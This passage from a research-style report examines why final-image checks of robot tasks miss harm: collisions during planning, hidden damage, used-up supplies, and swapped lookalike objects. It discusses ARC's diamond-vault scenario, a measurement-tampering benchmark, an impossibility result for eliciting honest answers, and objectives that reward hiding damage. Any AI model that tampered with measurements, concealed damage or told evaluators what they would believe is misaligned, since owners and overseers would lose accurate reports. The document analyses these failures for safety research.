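Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro have made similar mistakes. Before its safety training, Lee and colleagues' Qwen3-VL-32B agent completed 21 of the 32 tasks, but only one safely. Yang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 248 household scenarios where the risk comes from how objects are placed relative to one another. GPT-5.4 did best, with 73% task success and 40% safe success. The gap between these two rates calls for the same caution as in IS-Bench, because safe success again includes conditions on the end state.

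The 72 scenarios in which one object supports another are more informative, because the failures there come mainly from doing things in the wrong order, such as moving a supporting object before taking off whatever stands on it. GPT-5.4 completed 79% of these tasks but only 49% safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70% and 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69% and 40%. In control scenarios without the support, all three models completed 93% or 94% of tasks safely, so general clumsiness doesn't explain the result. Some failures in the support scenarios would still be visible in the final image, since a fallen object may well stay on the floor.

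Recognizing the risky moment is hard even for a model that only monitors the robot. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) took IS-Bench tasks with before-step conditions, showed models the scene and the next proposed action at each step, and asked whether the action was dangerous. GPT-5.1 caught 64% of the dangerous steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88%, but only 22% of its warnings were correct.

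### Collisions while the model is thinking

In IS-Bench, nothing changes unless the agent acts. Real homes and streets keep changing while a model computes its next action, and this delay can also lead to harm that is over before the task ends. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated robot that travels 36 routes through five city maps, among pedestrians and vehicles. The study tested eight vision-language models from 2026 as the robot's controller. In the most crowded setting, each model attempted every route twice, once with the simulator paused while the model computed its next action and once with the simulator still running.

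| | World pauses | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |

Collisions rose 12.3-fold, while the share of trips reaching the destination hardly changed. Of the 288 trips in the moving world, only two were free of collisions, hazards and traffic violations. About 84% of the collisions happened while the model was still choosing its next action. A picture of the robot at its destination would look much the same after 3 collisions as after 40. Xu and colleagues therefore score arrival and safety separately, on the principle that arriving does not cancel what happened earlier.

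The factor of 12.3 may not be due to timing alone. The two versions used different prompts, and the one for the moving world encouraged shorter moves in busy scenes. With shorter moves, the robot stops more often to plan, so there are more chances for something to run into it. The simulator also counts contacts, not injuries. Real pedestrians would presumably walk around a stopped robot, so 40 collisions per trip isn't a forecast for a real street. Still, all eight models had more collisions in the moving world, so the direction of the result is clear.

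When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, the models chose somewhat better actions, and collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip. But the longer pauses raised collisions during thinking from 34.3 to 56.1, and no trip was free of safety events. Task success stayed at about 94% to 95% despite the added collisions.

Goal-image planners could face the same problem. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan each action and bases its predictions on a camera image taken before it starts planning. In that time, a child or a pet could walk into the arm's path.

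### Judging a run from more than its last frame

A model partway through a task must also identify what has already gone wrong and whether it can still fix it. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 540 tasks, each showing two to eight frames of a run in chronological order. The model must choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed under constraints, recover from a failure, or hand over to a human. It must also identify any risk and propose a next action. An answer counts only if every part that applies is right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 60.9%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%.

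Cui and colleagues let a robot recover from a failure by itself only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy; otherwise, it should hand over to a human. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over in 22.2% of the cases that the robot could have fixed, and chose to recover in 5.7% of the cases that needed a human. The second error is rarer but more worrying here, because a robot that tidies up after irreversible harm may leave a scene that looks fine. When asked to classify situations as recoverable or not, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 58.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 54.8%.

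Cui and colleagues also tested how much the earlier frames matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.4% with all the frames and 43.1% with only the latest one. When the earlier frames were shuffled, it scored 44.4%, hardly better than without them. So both the content of the earlier frames and their order helped the model choose a response. The result doesn't show that the runs contained erased harm, since earlier frames can also help by showing which way something is moving. The frames come from generated video, and the models judged the runs without controlling a robot. The other four models in this comparison all scored below 30% even with every frame, and lost only about 1 to 3 points without the earlier ones.

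## Damage and consumption that last but cannot be seen

Hidden harm, such as the crack in run C, outlasts the run. It differs from erased harm in that a better inspection at the end would find it. The paper towels used up in run B count as hidden harm. The traces of coffee left in the table after that run don't, because they are only evidence of a spill that is over, and the table needs no repair.

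How good the inspection has to be depends on what hides the harm. The harm may be inside an object, like a crack below the surface, a weakened joint, bacteria in food or spoiled milk. A closed container may hide it, as when a carton has been emptied or a battery drained. Another object may block the view, or the harm may be outside the frame. It may also be in plain view but too small for the camera or the encoder to pick up.

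### Damage below the surface

Aircraft engineers know this problem well from carbon-fiber composite, which is made of thin layers of carbon fiber in resin. A dropped tool or a hailstone can crack the resin and separate the layers while leaving only a shallow dent. Engineers call this barely visible impact damage. The separated layers buckle more easily under compression, which weakens the part. Meireman, Verboven and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Velocity Impact Resistance and Compression After Impact Strength*, define such damage by a dent less than 0.3 mm deep, while *Characterisation and Application of Bio-Inspired Hybrid Composite Sensors* gives a usual range of 0.3 to 0.5 mm. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that finding it can require specially trained technicians and special equipment.

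Nettles and Jackson (2009), in *Developing a Material Strength Design Value Based on Compression After Impact Damage*, measured how much a dent reveals. They tested panels for a section of NASA's Ares I rocket, with carbon-fiber sheets on both sides of an aluminum honeycomb. They dropped a weight on each panel, measured the dent, and then compressed the panel until it failed. Panels that they had not hit failed at about 480 megapascals (MPa). Three of the panels that they did hit show how misleading the dent can be:

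| Dent depth | Width of internal damage | Remaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 mm | 18 mm | 334 MPa |
| 0.19 mm | 9 mm | 552 MPa |
| 0.56 mm | 24 mm | 314 MPa |

The panel with the 0.15 mm dent was about 31% weaker than an undamaged one, and the panel with a dent almost four times as deep was about 35% weaker. The middle panel was stronger than the undamaged ones, so panel strength also varies for other reasons. Across all the panels, those with deeper dents tended to be weaker, but the scatter was so wide that Nettles and Jackson judged dent depth a poor indicator of strength.

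The internal widths came from flash thermography, in which a strobe light warms the surface and an infrared camera watches it cool. Damaged areas cool more slowly. Panels that showed no damage under thermography had lost no strength that mattered. For a given amount of damage, designers could count on 80% of the average strength if they used thermography, but only 71% if they judged the damage by the dent.

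Meireman and colleagues found the same mismatch between surface dents and internal damage. A thin layer of nanofibers between the carbon layers reduced the area of internal damage by 30% to 50% but left the dents about as deep, so somebody looking at the surface could not have told the two materials apart.

Even an X-ray can be a poor guide to how much strength a damaged part has lost. In *Comparative Impact Response, Damage, and Healing Performance of CFRP Laminates*, Shevtsova, Rougier and colleagues (2026) hit carbon-fiber sheets with energies of 5 and 10 joules. Ten joules is roughly the energy of a 1 kg tool dropped one meter. The 5-joule impact left a faint mark on a 1.45 mm sheet, which kept 89% of its strength, and X-ray imaging showed a disturbed region inside. A 3.3 mm sheet kept 98% of its strength after 5 joules but only 64% after 10. That was the largest loss in the study, yet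 the damaged region was hard to see in the X-ray image.

These sheets also contained a material that repairs cracks when heated. After the 5-joule impact, half an hour at 150 °C restored the thin sheet to about 99% of its original strength, erasing nearly all the hidden damage. The thick sheet recovered to only 79% after the 10-joule impact, so some of its hidden damage remained.

These percentages don't apply to a ceramic mug, but the broader finding does carry over, that an object with an almost unmarked surface may have lost anywhere from none to a third of its strength. The surface may still reveal more about strength than dent depth alone. Hasebe, Higuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset of compression after impact testing on carbon fiber reinforced plastic laminates*, published measurements of 420 damaged specimens so that others can try to predict strength from the visible and internal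 damage. They recorded the dents with a 3D surface scanner, which captures much more detail than a robot's camera.

### Bruises that show up later

When an apple hits something hard, cells under the peel break and the flesh slowly turns brown. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep spectral–spatial learning for robust bruise detection and internal damage estimation* that the peel often looks unchanged during the first day, so people and ordinary color cameras have trouble seeing the bruise. If a robot drops an apple and puts it back in the bowl, the final image can match the goal image, and the owner finds a brown patch the next day.

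Ryu and colleagues dropped steel balls on 87 Fuji apples and took images at seven times, from within an hour of the impact to 18 days later. The weakest impact had about as much energy as one of these apples falling 6 cm. Their camera split light into 224 narrow bands across the visible colors and part of the near infrared. Their best model used the bands from deep orange to near infrared and reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means every bruise found and no false alarms. It also scored 0.98 on the images from the first hour.

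That result may slightly overstate how well the method works. Every apple in the study had a bruise, so the experiment hardly tested for false alarms on unbruised fruit. People also marked the reference bruises on near-infrared images, so a bruise invisible in the near infrared would not have counted as a miss.

Visible light also helped the model find bruises. When Ryu and colleagues restricted it to the bands from violet to orange, the overlap between the predicted and marked bruises fell from 0.86 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That test pooled fresh and old bruises and used 18 separate bands, whereas an ordinary camera records three broad ones, so it doesn't show that a robot's camera could find a fresh bruise. Other instruments can find fresh bruises. *Nondestructive Detection and Quantification of Blueberry Bruising* cites X-ray imaging that found apple bruises with over 90%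 accuracy, and magnetic resonance imaging that found avocado bruises immediately after impact but costs too much for the food industry.

The easiest way to improve the inspection is to wait. A second photograph from the same camera a day later could show the bruise, and one taken after a few days might also show mold or a slow leak. Waiting doesn't help with the carbon-fiber panels, which may look the same until they fail under a load. It also makes blame harder to assign, since somebody else may have dropped the apple in the meantime. And the planner can't use the later photograph when it chooses an action, because its predictions stop at the end of the plan.

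### Supplies that run out

A milk carton looks the same from outside whether it is full or empty, and a switched-off flashlight looks the same whether its battery is charged or dead. Using things up is harmful when it takes more than the task needs, or takes the last of something that somebody was counting on. Otherwise it is an ordinary part of the task. Wiping a table takes paper towels, and an owner who asks for coffee expects to have less coffee afterward.

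A goal image sets no limit on damage or consumption. When a robot wipes up a spill, the view of the clean table and the score are the same whether it uses two sheets of paper towel or forty. The image also doesn't limit how much detergent or electricity the robot uses, or how much it dulls a kitchen knife.

Final-image checks also keep no running total, so they can miss consumption that adds up over time. A robot that wastes ten sheets a day empties a roll of 100 in ten days, and its owner could look at ten final images without finding anything wrong.

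Missing supplies are among the easiest hidden harms to find if an inspector looks in the right place. A full one-liter carton weighs about a kilogram and an empty one almost nothing, so the inspector can tell them apart by lifting them. But the inspector also needs to know how much there was at the start, because a half-empty carton may have been half empty before the robot handled it, just as a cracked panel may have been cracked already.

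### Blocked views

In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained robots by reinforcement learning and used GPT-5.5 to judge from images whether each attempt succeeded. Their method, VLMeg, avoids relying on the last frame, because the robot's arm may block the view or the clearest moment may already have passed. A video model first generates an example of the task going well. VLMeg then searches the whole attempt for the frame that most resembles the end of that example, and GPT-5.5 judges that frame.

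For comparison, Liu and colleagues had the model judge the last frame of every attempt. In the three simulated tasks where they measured accuracy, these verdicts were less accurate, and the robots trained on them succeeded less often.

The arm's position can mislead the model even when the arm blocks nothing. In a test with a faucet that was in clear view throughout, the model judged every image correctly when the arm was about where it would be in a successful demonstration. When the arm was somewhere else, the model answered "failed" 80% of the time whether or not the faucet was closed, so its answers carried no information about the faucet.

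VLMeg's choice of frame makes sense for checking whether the robot ever completed the task, but it would be a bad way to look for damage. If the mug stands on the shelf for a second and then falls off behind it, the frame that looks most like a success comes from before the fall. To inspect for damage, it would be better to move the arm aside and take another picture. To find harm outside the frame, someone has to turn the camera or walk into the kitchen.

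### Differences too small to notice

A small chip can disappear before the encoder receives the image. *DUET-DINO* (Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues, 2026), a planning system with two cameras, shrinks each image from 1280 × 720 pixels to 224 × 224. If the image shows an area one meter wide, a chip 2 mm wide covers two or three pixels in the original and less than half a pixel in the reduced version. The owner could find the chip by enlarging the original, but the planner receives almost no trace of it. Any trace that survives counts for very little in the average over all patches, as in run E.

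A vision-language model could check the images instead. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested how well such models notice small differences. They showed the models pairs of frames of robots moving objects around a simulated kitchen and asked which frame showed more progress. Some pairs came from a single successful attempt. In others, one frame came from a success and the other from a failure with the same starting position. The researchers note that a gripper only 1 mm out of place can make an attempt fail.

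Google's Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 71% across the eight tasks. Two methods designed to judge progress did better, at 72.1% and 61.0%, but they too depended on large differences. Earlier methods averaged 73% when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but 56% when they were one to five seconds apart.

The images did contain the information, though. After Sudhakar and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on the robot's own successes and failures, it was right 93.6% of the time, and 91.4% with objects it had not seen in training. It lost only about two points on the closely spaced frames. On recordings of real robots, the trained model scored 90.0%, compared with 55.4% for Gemini 3.

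So a model trained on what to look for can detect some harm that a general-purpose model overlooks. Examples of failure were an important part of the training, since a version trained only on successes did 26% worse at telling successes from failures. To train a model to detect chipped mugs, frayed cables and scratched tables, somebody would presumably have to supply pictures of each. The experiment measured progress on tasks and included no damage of this kind, so it is unknown how well training on one kind of damage would carry over to another.

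### What more cameras can and cannot add

The obvious reply to much of this is to install more cameras. DUET-DINO shows what a second one does for planning. It combines a fixed camera beside the table with one on the robot's wrist, and the goal is a pair of images, one for each camera. The cost is

J = (ℓ_side + ℓ_wrist) / (ℓ_side + ℓ_wrist)₀

where each ℓ is the distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal embedding for that camera, and the bottom line is the same sum for a robot that does nothing.

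Nilavadi and colleagues first had a simulated arm reach for ten different objects, with 100 runs for each version of the system. They then tested reaches at a particular angle, with 40 runs for each version.

| Cameras | Reach | Angled reach |
|---|---|---|
| Side only | 18% | 25% |
| Wrist only | 79% | 62.5% |
| Both, with separate world models | 78% | 55% |
| Both, with linked world models (DUET-DINO) | 92% | 72.5% |

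Adding the side camera's cost to the wrist camera's did not improve performance by itself. Performance improved when the researchers trained the two world models together and let each use information from the other camera. On a real robot, the linked version succeeded in 8 of 30 angled reaches, compared with 5 for the separate models and 1 for the wrist camera alone. The real robot had a smaller planning budget, which accounts for part of the drop from the simulator.

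These tests measured where the hand ended up, and nothing in them got damaged. A second view should still help with a crack on the far side of a mug, if it covers that side and someone photographed that side for the goal. The crack would then raise the cost in one view. But that view supplies only half of the 392 patches in the comparison, so a small defect makes up a smaller share of the comparison than it would with one camera.

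How much extra cameras can do therefore depends on what conceals the harm:

| What conceals the harm | Would more ordinary cameras show it? | What else would find it? |
|---|---|---|
| An object or the robot's arm | Yes, from a clear angle | Moving whatever is in the way |
| The edge of the frame | Yes, if one covers the area | Turning the existing camera |
| Small size | Often, if one is close and the software keeps the detail | A person with the object in hand |
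| The surface of the object | Rarely | X-rays, thermography, a load test, sometimes waiting |
| A closed container | No | Opening it, weighing it or testing the battery |

A wrist camera could look inside the carton if the robot opened it first. But an open carton doesn't match a goal image that shows a closed one, so the robot would have to close it again before the final image. These extra steps wouldn't improve the score, so a planner that uses only this score has no reason to include them.

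## Replacing an object with a lookalike

In run D, the robot breaks the blue mug and puts another of the same model on the shelf. The new mug holds coffee just as well, so whether anything is wrong depends partly on what the owner means by "the same mug".

Two mugs fresh from one mold may be exactly alike, meaning that nobody could tell them apart by examining them. They are still two mugs, and if one breaks, the other stays whole. Numerical identity, the relation that a thing has only to itself, obeys a rule that philosophers call Leibniz's law. If a and b are one and the same thing, then whatever is true of a is true of b:

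if a = b, then F(a) ⇔ F(b) for every property F

If a and b differ in any way at the same moment, such as by being in different places, they are therefore two things. The claim that things alike in every way must be one thing is more controversial. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres with all the same features, which seems to be a counterexample. A robot's owner faces a simpler problem, because a camera records so few properties that two matching images show only that the objects look alike from one side.

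Leibniz's law compares things at one moment, but objects change. A mug that was whole on Monday and has a chip on Tuesday is still the same mug. Comparing it with Monday's photograph can therefore mislead, since the original may no longer match and a replacement may match perfectly. Roughly, Tuesday's mug is the same one because it has followed an unbroken path through space and time with no sudden change of material, and a single image does not record that history.

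The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of lookalikes. Suppose a rack has six slots, each assigned to a different patient, and holds six blood samples in tubes that look the same to the camera. There are 6! = 720 ways to arrange the tubes, and all of them produce the same image, but only one puts every sample in the right slot.

### When a swap does harm

A swap can do harm because the copy differs in a way the image doesn't show, because the owner loses an original that mattered to them, or because records now point to the wrong object. These problems can occur separately or together.

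| Object | Hidden difference | Loss of the original | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Only if the new one is counterfeit | Rarely | Only if somebody noted the serial number |
| Factory-made mug | Usually none that matters | Usually none | None |
| Grandmother's mug | Possibly | Yes | Rarely |
| Signed print | Yes, if the copy is a reproduction | Yes | Yes, if a certificate gives the print's number |
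| Labeled blood sample | Yes, if the blood is another patient's | Yes, if the patient must give blood again | Yes |
| Medicine of the same color | Yes, if it is a different drug | Rarely | Yes, if the drug or batch differs from the box |

The kind of object alone doesn't determine whether a swap is harmful. Someone who lends a friend $20 doesn't expect the same note back, but the particular note matters if the police need it as evidence or if a shopkeeper framed it as the first money the shop ever took.

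The medicine is the most dangerous case because a white tablet of the wrong drug can look just like the right one and could kill the person who takes it. A generic tablet with the same active ingredient will usually do no harm, but if it is in another maker's box, the batch number on the box is wrong. If the tablet's batch is recalled, the patient may not find out.

Wrong records can do harm even when nothing breaks or goes missing. If the robot knocks two unlabeled tubes out of the rack and puts each back in the other's slot, no blood is lost, but each patient may get the other's diagnosis. Labels would reveal the swap if the camera could read them, but they wouldn't reveal that the robot had spilled a tube and refilled it with another patient's blood.

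Collectors pay for the print because the artist signed that particular sheet, and even a flawless reproduction lacks that history. Another signed print from the same edition is a much closer substitute, though it has a different number and wouldn't match the owner's certificate. The grandmother's mug also matters for its past, but no other mug of the same design could replace it, because she drank from only that one.

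### The case for the perfect copy

There is a serious argument that replacing an interchangeable good with a perfect copy harms nobody. Lawyers and economists call goods fungible when any unit can replace another. A neighbor who borrows a cup of sugar returns different sugar, and nobody objects. If the new mug is as good as the old one in every respect the owner cares about, the owner can use it just as they used the old one. Many people would be glad to have a robot replace a broken glass without bothering them.

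For a factory-made mug the argument is right, provided that somebody has accounted for the replacement. If the robot took it from the owner's cupboard, the owner had two mugs and now has one. If the robot ordered it online, somebody paid for it. Either way, the loss is outside the final image, like the used-up paper towels in run B. As with the repaired drawer, the owner also doesn't learn that the robot breaks things.

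The argument is weaker for the grandmother's mug. The owner wanted to keep that mug, and falsely believing they still have it doesn't satisfy that wish. A defender of the argument has to say that an owner who never finds out has lost nothing, because their experiences are the same as if the mug had survived. That reasoning would also excuse a jeweler who secretly kept a customer's wedding ring and handed back an equally valuable copy, which few people would accept.

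Whether an object is interchangeable therefore depends on why its owner wants it. Two people may own the same model of mug, and only one may mind a replacement, even though photographs of their tidy shelves could be identical. A robot that can't tell which kind of owner it has can ask, which only briefly interrupts them. If it replaces the mug without asking, the owner may lose something that nobody can restore.

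The argument also assumes that the copy is perfect, which a final-image check can't establish. The wrong tablet would pass too.

### The diamond in the vault

AI safety researchers know the problem of substitution mainly from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One model predicts what the cameras will record after a given sequence of actions, and a search procedure looks for sequences whose predicted recordings look good to people. A goal-image planner works the same way, except that it uses the distance between embeddings instead of human judgment.

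Some of the sequences keep the diamond safe. Others leave a fake in its place or tamper with the cameras, and every camera image still looks right. People can't tell which sequences are safe by reading them, because the sequences are too complicated to follow. The scenario is harder than run D in one respect, because people can't detect the problem even when they see the full predicted recordings instead of just the last frame.

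The swap may still be detectable. To predict the recordings correctly, the model may have had to infer that a fake would replace the diamond. If so, the model contains that information even though no image shows it. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from a contest for solutions, describes a second component, the reporter, which would translate the model's information into answers people can understand. The difficulty is training a reporter that reveals the swap instead of repeating what people would conclude from the video. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

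A follow-up, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes a version in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but for a different reason. Normally it stays the same because the cameras keep receiving light from one stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, it does so because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and made a fake that reflects light in the same way.

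ARC extends the reasoning to a replica perfect down to the position of each atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them. In the robbery, somebody carefully arranged an enormous disturbance to end with the same pattern of atoms. The two cases have different causes, even though no inspection of the final object could tell them apart. ARC suggests that one could simply define "the diamond was not stolen" to mean that it continues to appear for the normal reason.

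This comes close to a working test of numerical identity, because it looks at what connects the earlier object to the later one. It doesn't measure harm, so it would flag a harmless exchange of banknotes as readily as the theft of a diamond. It also needs a precise account of what it means for one explanation to cover a new case, which ARC acknowledged it didn't yet have.

### A vault made of code

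*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into a test for language models. It introduced four text datasets, one of which consists of short Python programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it. A "protector" then takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. At the end, the program takes three measurements, which check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

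In one example, the program puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault. It also rewrites two of the vault's functions, so that one always returns a diamond's shine and the other always prints "Diamond". Then the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive.

The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always agreed with the truth, and 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real ones. The model got no labels to tell the fake positives from the real ones. It first learned to predict the measurements. The task was then to turn it into a detector that gives real positives higher scores than fake ones. The detector's grade was the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

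Across the four datasets, the best techniques beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the maximum. The diamond task was easy with the true labels, so the model could learn the distinction when somebody knew which examples were fake. An owner who has never noticed a swap can't supply those labels.

The benchmark is easier than run D because the model reads the whole program, including the line in which the robber takes the diamond, whereas a final-image check includes no such record. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the vault still holds the same diamond. Roger and colleagues count the diamond as safe if the vault contains any object of the program's "Diamond" type, so a robber who swapped it for another genuine diamond would leave a real positive. That rule is sensible if the vault's owner cares about the stone's value, but it wouldn't suit the grandmother's mug.

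### Why correct feedback does not guarantee an honest answer

Suppose the owner trains a model to answer the question "Is this my grandmother's mug?" by rewarding correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of such training methods can't guarantee an honest model, even if the owner never makes a mistake during training.

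They define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable given what it observes. If a model gives a 70% probability to the mug being a copy, the honest answer is "copy", even if the mug later turns out to be the original. They contrast an honest model with an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. Applied to the mug, the argument runs as follows:

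1. During training, the owner judges every case correctly. Perhaps nobody swapped any mugs, or all the copies were easy to spot.
2. In those cases, a capable honest model and an evaluation simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward.
3. The training method is indifferent between models that perform equally well in training. It may therefore produce either one.
4. Later, the robot carries out run D, and the owner would mistake the copy for the original. The honest model answers "copy" and the evaluation simulator answers "original".

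The theorem applies if the evaluator would go wrong in at least one kind of situation outside training. It shows only that training may produce the evaluation simulator, and it gives no estimate of how often this happens.

A companion theorem reaches a stronger conclusion for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes during training. If the model can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every model that is optimal under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. For example, if the training data include unnoticed swaps and the owner always accepts the copy, an honest model loses reward each time it answers "copy". This theorem has more conditions, and holds for almost all environments in which the model makes a single decision and its answer affects only its reward.

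The assumption of indifference matters most for what to do next. Real training methods may favor some models over others that perform equally well, perhaps because they are simpler for a network to learn, but nobody can assume that this preference favors honesty. A method that also examines the model's internal workings would fall outside the theorem if it could tell the two kinds of model apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work explore feedback from interpretability research, which studies those workings.

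They also assume that the model and the people who train it use the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This assumption may fail for questions about identity. If a model represents only what kind of object is in each place, it has no belief about whether this is the original mug, so no answer could honestly report one.

The theorem also does not apply to facts that the evaluator can always observe. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from Uranus's orbit until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An owner who knows of a scratch on the underside of the mug can pick up the mug and look for it.

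### What counts as the same object in robotics

Many robotics systems have no variable for numerical identity, often because their tasks don't need one. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well robots imitate demonstrations in new scenes, describes an object as

O = (A, G, S)

where A is its appearance, G its geometry and S its category. A separate term records how the objects are arranged. If two mugs with the same A, G and S change places, the description of the scene stays the same. That is reasonable for imitation, where the robot often has to repeat a task with different objects, but a system that used this description to check for swaps could never find a perfect one.

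Robots also confuse objects that a person could easily tell apart. In *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026), the success rates of three existing control methods fell to between 13% and 50% when similar objects were in the scene. The paper attributes this to perception that can distinguish whole scenes or categories of object, but not similar objects. The objects included cans of lemon soda and grape soda, which have different printing. So a robot may put the wrong object in place by mistake, without having broken the right one.

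*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) includes an explicit test for substitution. The paper uses 15 automatic checks to score goal images that software generates from a photograph of the current scene and a written instruction. In one check, a vision-language model judges whether the object at the destination is the same type as the one in the instruction. If the instruction was to put a sweet potato in the pan, corn in the pan counts as a substitution, but a different sweet potato does not.

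Another of their prompts does mention that a different object of the same kind might have been swapped in. But it directs the model to look for changes in shape, structure and appearance, so the replacement in run D would pass both tests. This standard is fair for a generated image, which can only resemble a physical mug, but it would be a poor one for judging what a robot did with real objects.

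### Goal images that show the wrong object

A generated goal image can contain a substitution before the robot has moved. Chatterjee and colleagues give several examples from their system, SGE-Goal. In one, the target was a yellow duck hidden in a box, and the system selected a yellow pepper instead. In another, the robot was supposed to have picked up a blue block, and a magenta block appeared in the drawer where the blue one had been. Objects that look nearly identical cause similar mistakes.

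If the goal image mistakenly shows the pepper in the duck's place, a robot that moves the pepper there will get an excellent score from a final-image check that uses the same image. Image generators also sometimes leave the object where it was and draw a second one at the destination. A robot could fully match that picture only by finding a second object.

Chatterjee and colleagues' evaluator estimated how often each generator changed the right object. The table shows these estimates, in percent, for simulated scenes from CALVIN, a benchmark for multi-step tasks, and for photographs of real robots from BridgeDataV2.

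| Image generator | CALVIN | BridgeDataV2 |
|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal, based on FLUX.1 Kontext | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| SGE-Goal, based on FLUX.2 klein | 34.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 31.8 | 33.6 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without SGE-Goal | 13.2 | 34.2 |

These rates probably exaggerate the problem. They also include cases where the target looks unchanged, which isn't a substitution. In addition, Chatterjee and colleagues tested a robot controller on single-step CALVIN tasks with a goal image and no written instruction. It succeeded in 34.7% and 35.6% of tasks with images from the two versions of SGE-Goal, compared with 36.2% with genuine images of the finished task. If nearly two thirds of the generated images had depicted the object incorrectly, the controller's success rate should have fallen much further.

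The rates are more useful for ranking the generators. In single-step tasks with another controller, ranking them by how often they got the right object gave almost the same order as ranking them by task success (correlation 0.98). How photographic the images looked had almost no correlation with success (0.03). An owner who finds a generated goal image lifelike has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it will direct the robot to the right mug.

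A written instruction makes the controller depend less on the goal image. With the goal image alone, task success differed by 20 percentage points between the best and worst of the nine generators. When the same controller also received the instruction, the difference shrank to 4 points, because the instruction was enough for most of the tasks it completed. The instruction "put the blue mug on the shelf" would help a robot whose goal image showed a red mug, but it wouldn't help the robot choose between two blue mugs.

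### Identity checks before and after grasping

Some robot software does treat identity as separate from appearance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Shared Executable Stacks for Zero-Shot Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, describe Recursia, a system in which an AI coding agent improves a shared library of robot programs. Before any object moves, the program saves a view of the scene with the target highlighted. Later it compares new views with that one:

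1. Before grasping, the program looks for the target at its recorded place. A candidate matches if it mostly overlaps the saved outline or if its center lies within 3 cm. If neither holds, a vision-language model searches the current view for the same physical object.
2. If the match is still in doubt, the model compares the saved view with the current candidate and answers yes, no or unsure. Its instructions state that "Similar appearance alone does not establish identity" and direct it to use nearby objects that haven't moved as landmarks.
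3. After the gripper lifts the object, the model compares it with the earlier views. It takes into account where the gripper closed and which place is now empty.
4. The robot may carry the object only if the identity check succeeds, the grip holds, the arm has completed the lift, and the object's base has risen at least 5 cm.

Even when two mugs are exactly alike, the newly empty spot is good evidence of which one the robot took. If the target stood on the left and the left-hand spot is now empty, the robot is probably holding the target. In run D, asking the same questions when the robot takes the replacement from the cupboard could expose the swap, because the mug in the saved view stood on the table.

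Chen and colleagues also report that such a check went wrong in an earlier version. The robot had correctly picked up a book, but the program then searched for the book again and found a similar one still on the table. It classified the lift as failed and opened the gripper, and later attempts to grasp the book failed. The fix was to recognize the second book as a separate object that hadn't moved.

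The checks can establish only that an object is the one in the saved view, so they can't detect a swap made before the task began. The model also still works from images, and telling it not to rely on appearance gives it no other evidence when two identical mugs have changed places out of sight. Finally, the program requires a confirmed identity for carrying an object but not for finishing the task. A separate check examines the object's identity and support after placement, but in the configuration that Chen and colleagues describe, the program goes on to the next step whatever the result, so a mix-up after the robot lets go would not stop it.

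## When the objective rewards hiding damage

A robot that breaks a mug and puts a duplicate on the shelf gets a perfect score, but that alone gives it no reason to break the mug. Saying that a goal image rewards damage may mean any of three things. Indifference means that harmful and harmless runs get the same score, so nothing steers the planner away from harm. Pressure means that a limit on time or plan length favors the harmful run when it is quicker. Incentive, the only one of the three that gives the robot a reason to hide damage, means that once something visible has broken, the score favors whatever restores the appearance.

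### Indifference

When a careful plan and a careless one score the same, the planner picks whichever one its search happens to sample. Suppose 3% of the movements that bring the mug to the shelf also crack its far side against the edge. The planner will then crack the mug in about 3% of runs. It won't search for ways to crack mugs, but it won't become more careful with more runs either, because a run scores the same whether or not the mug cracks.

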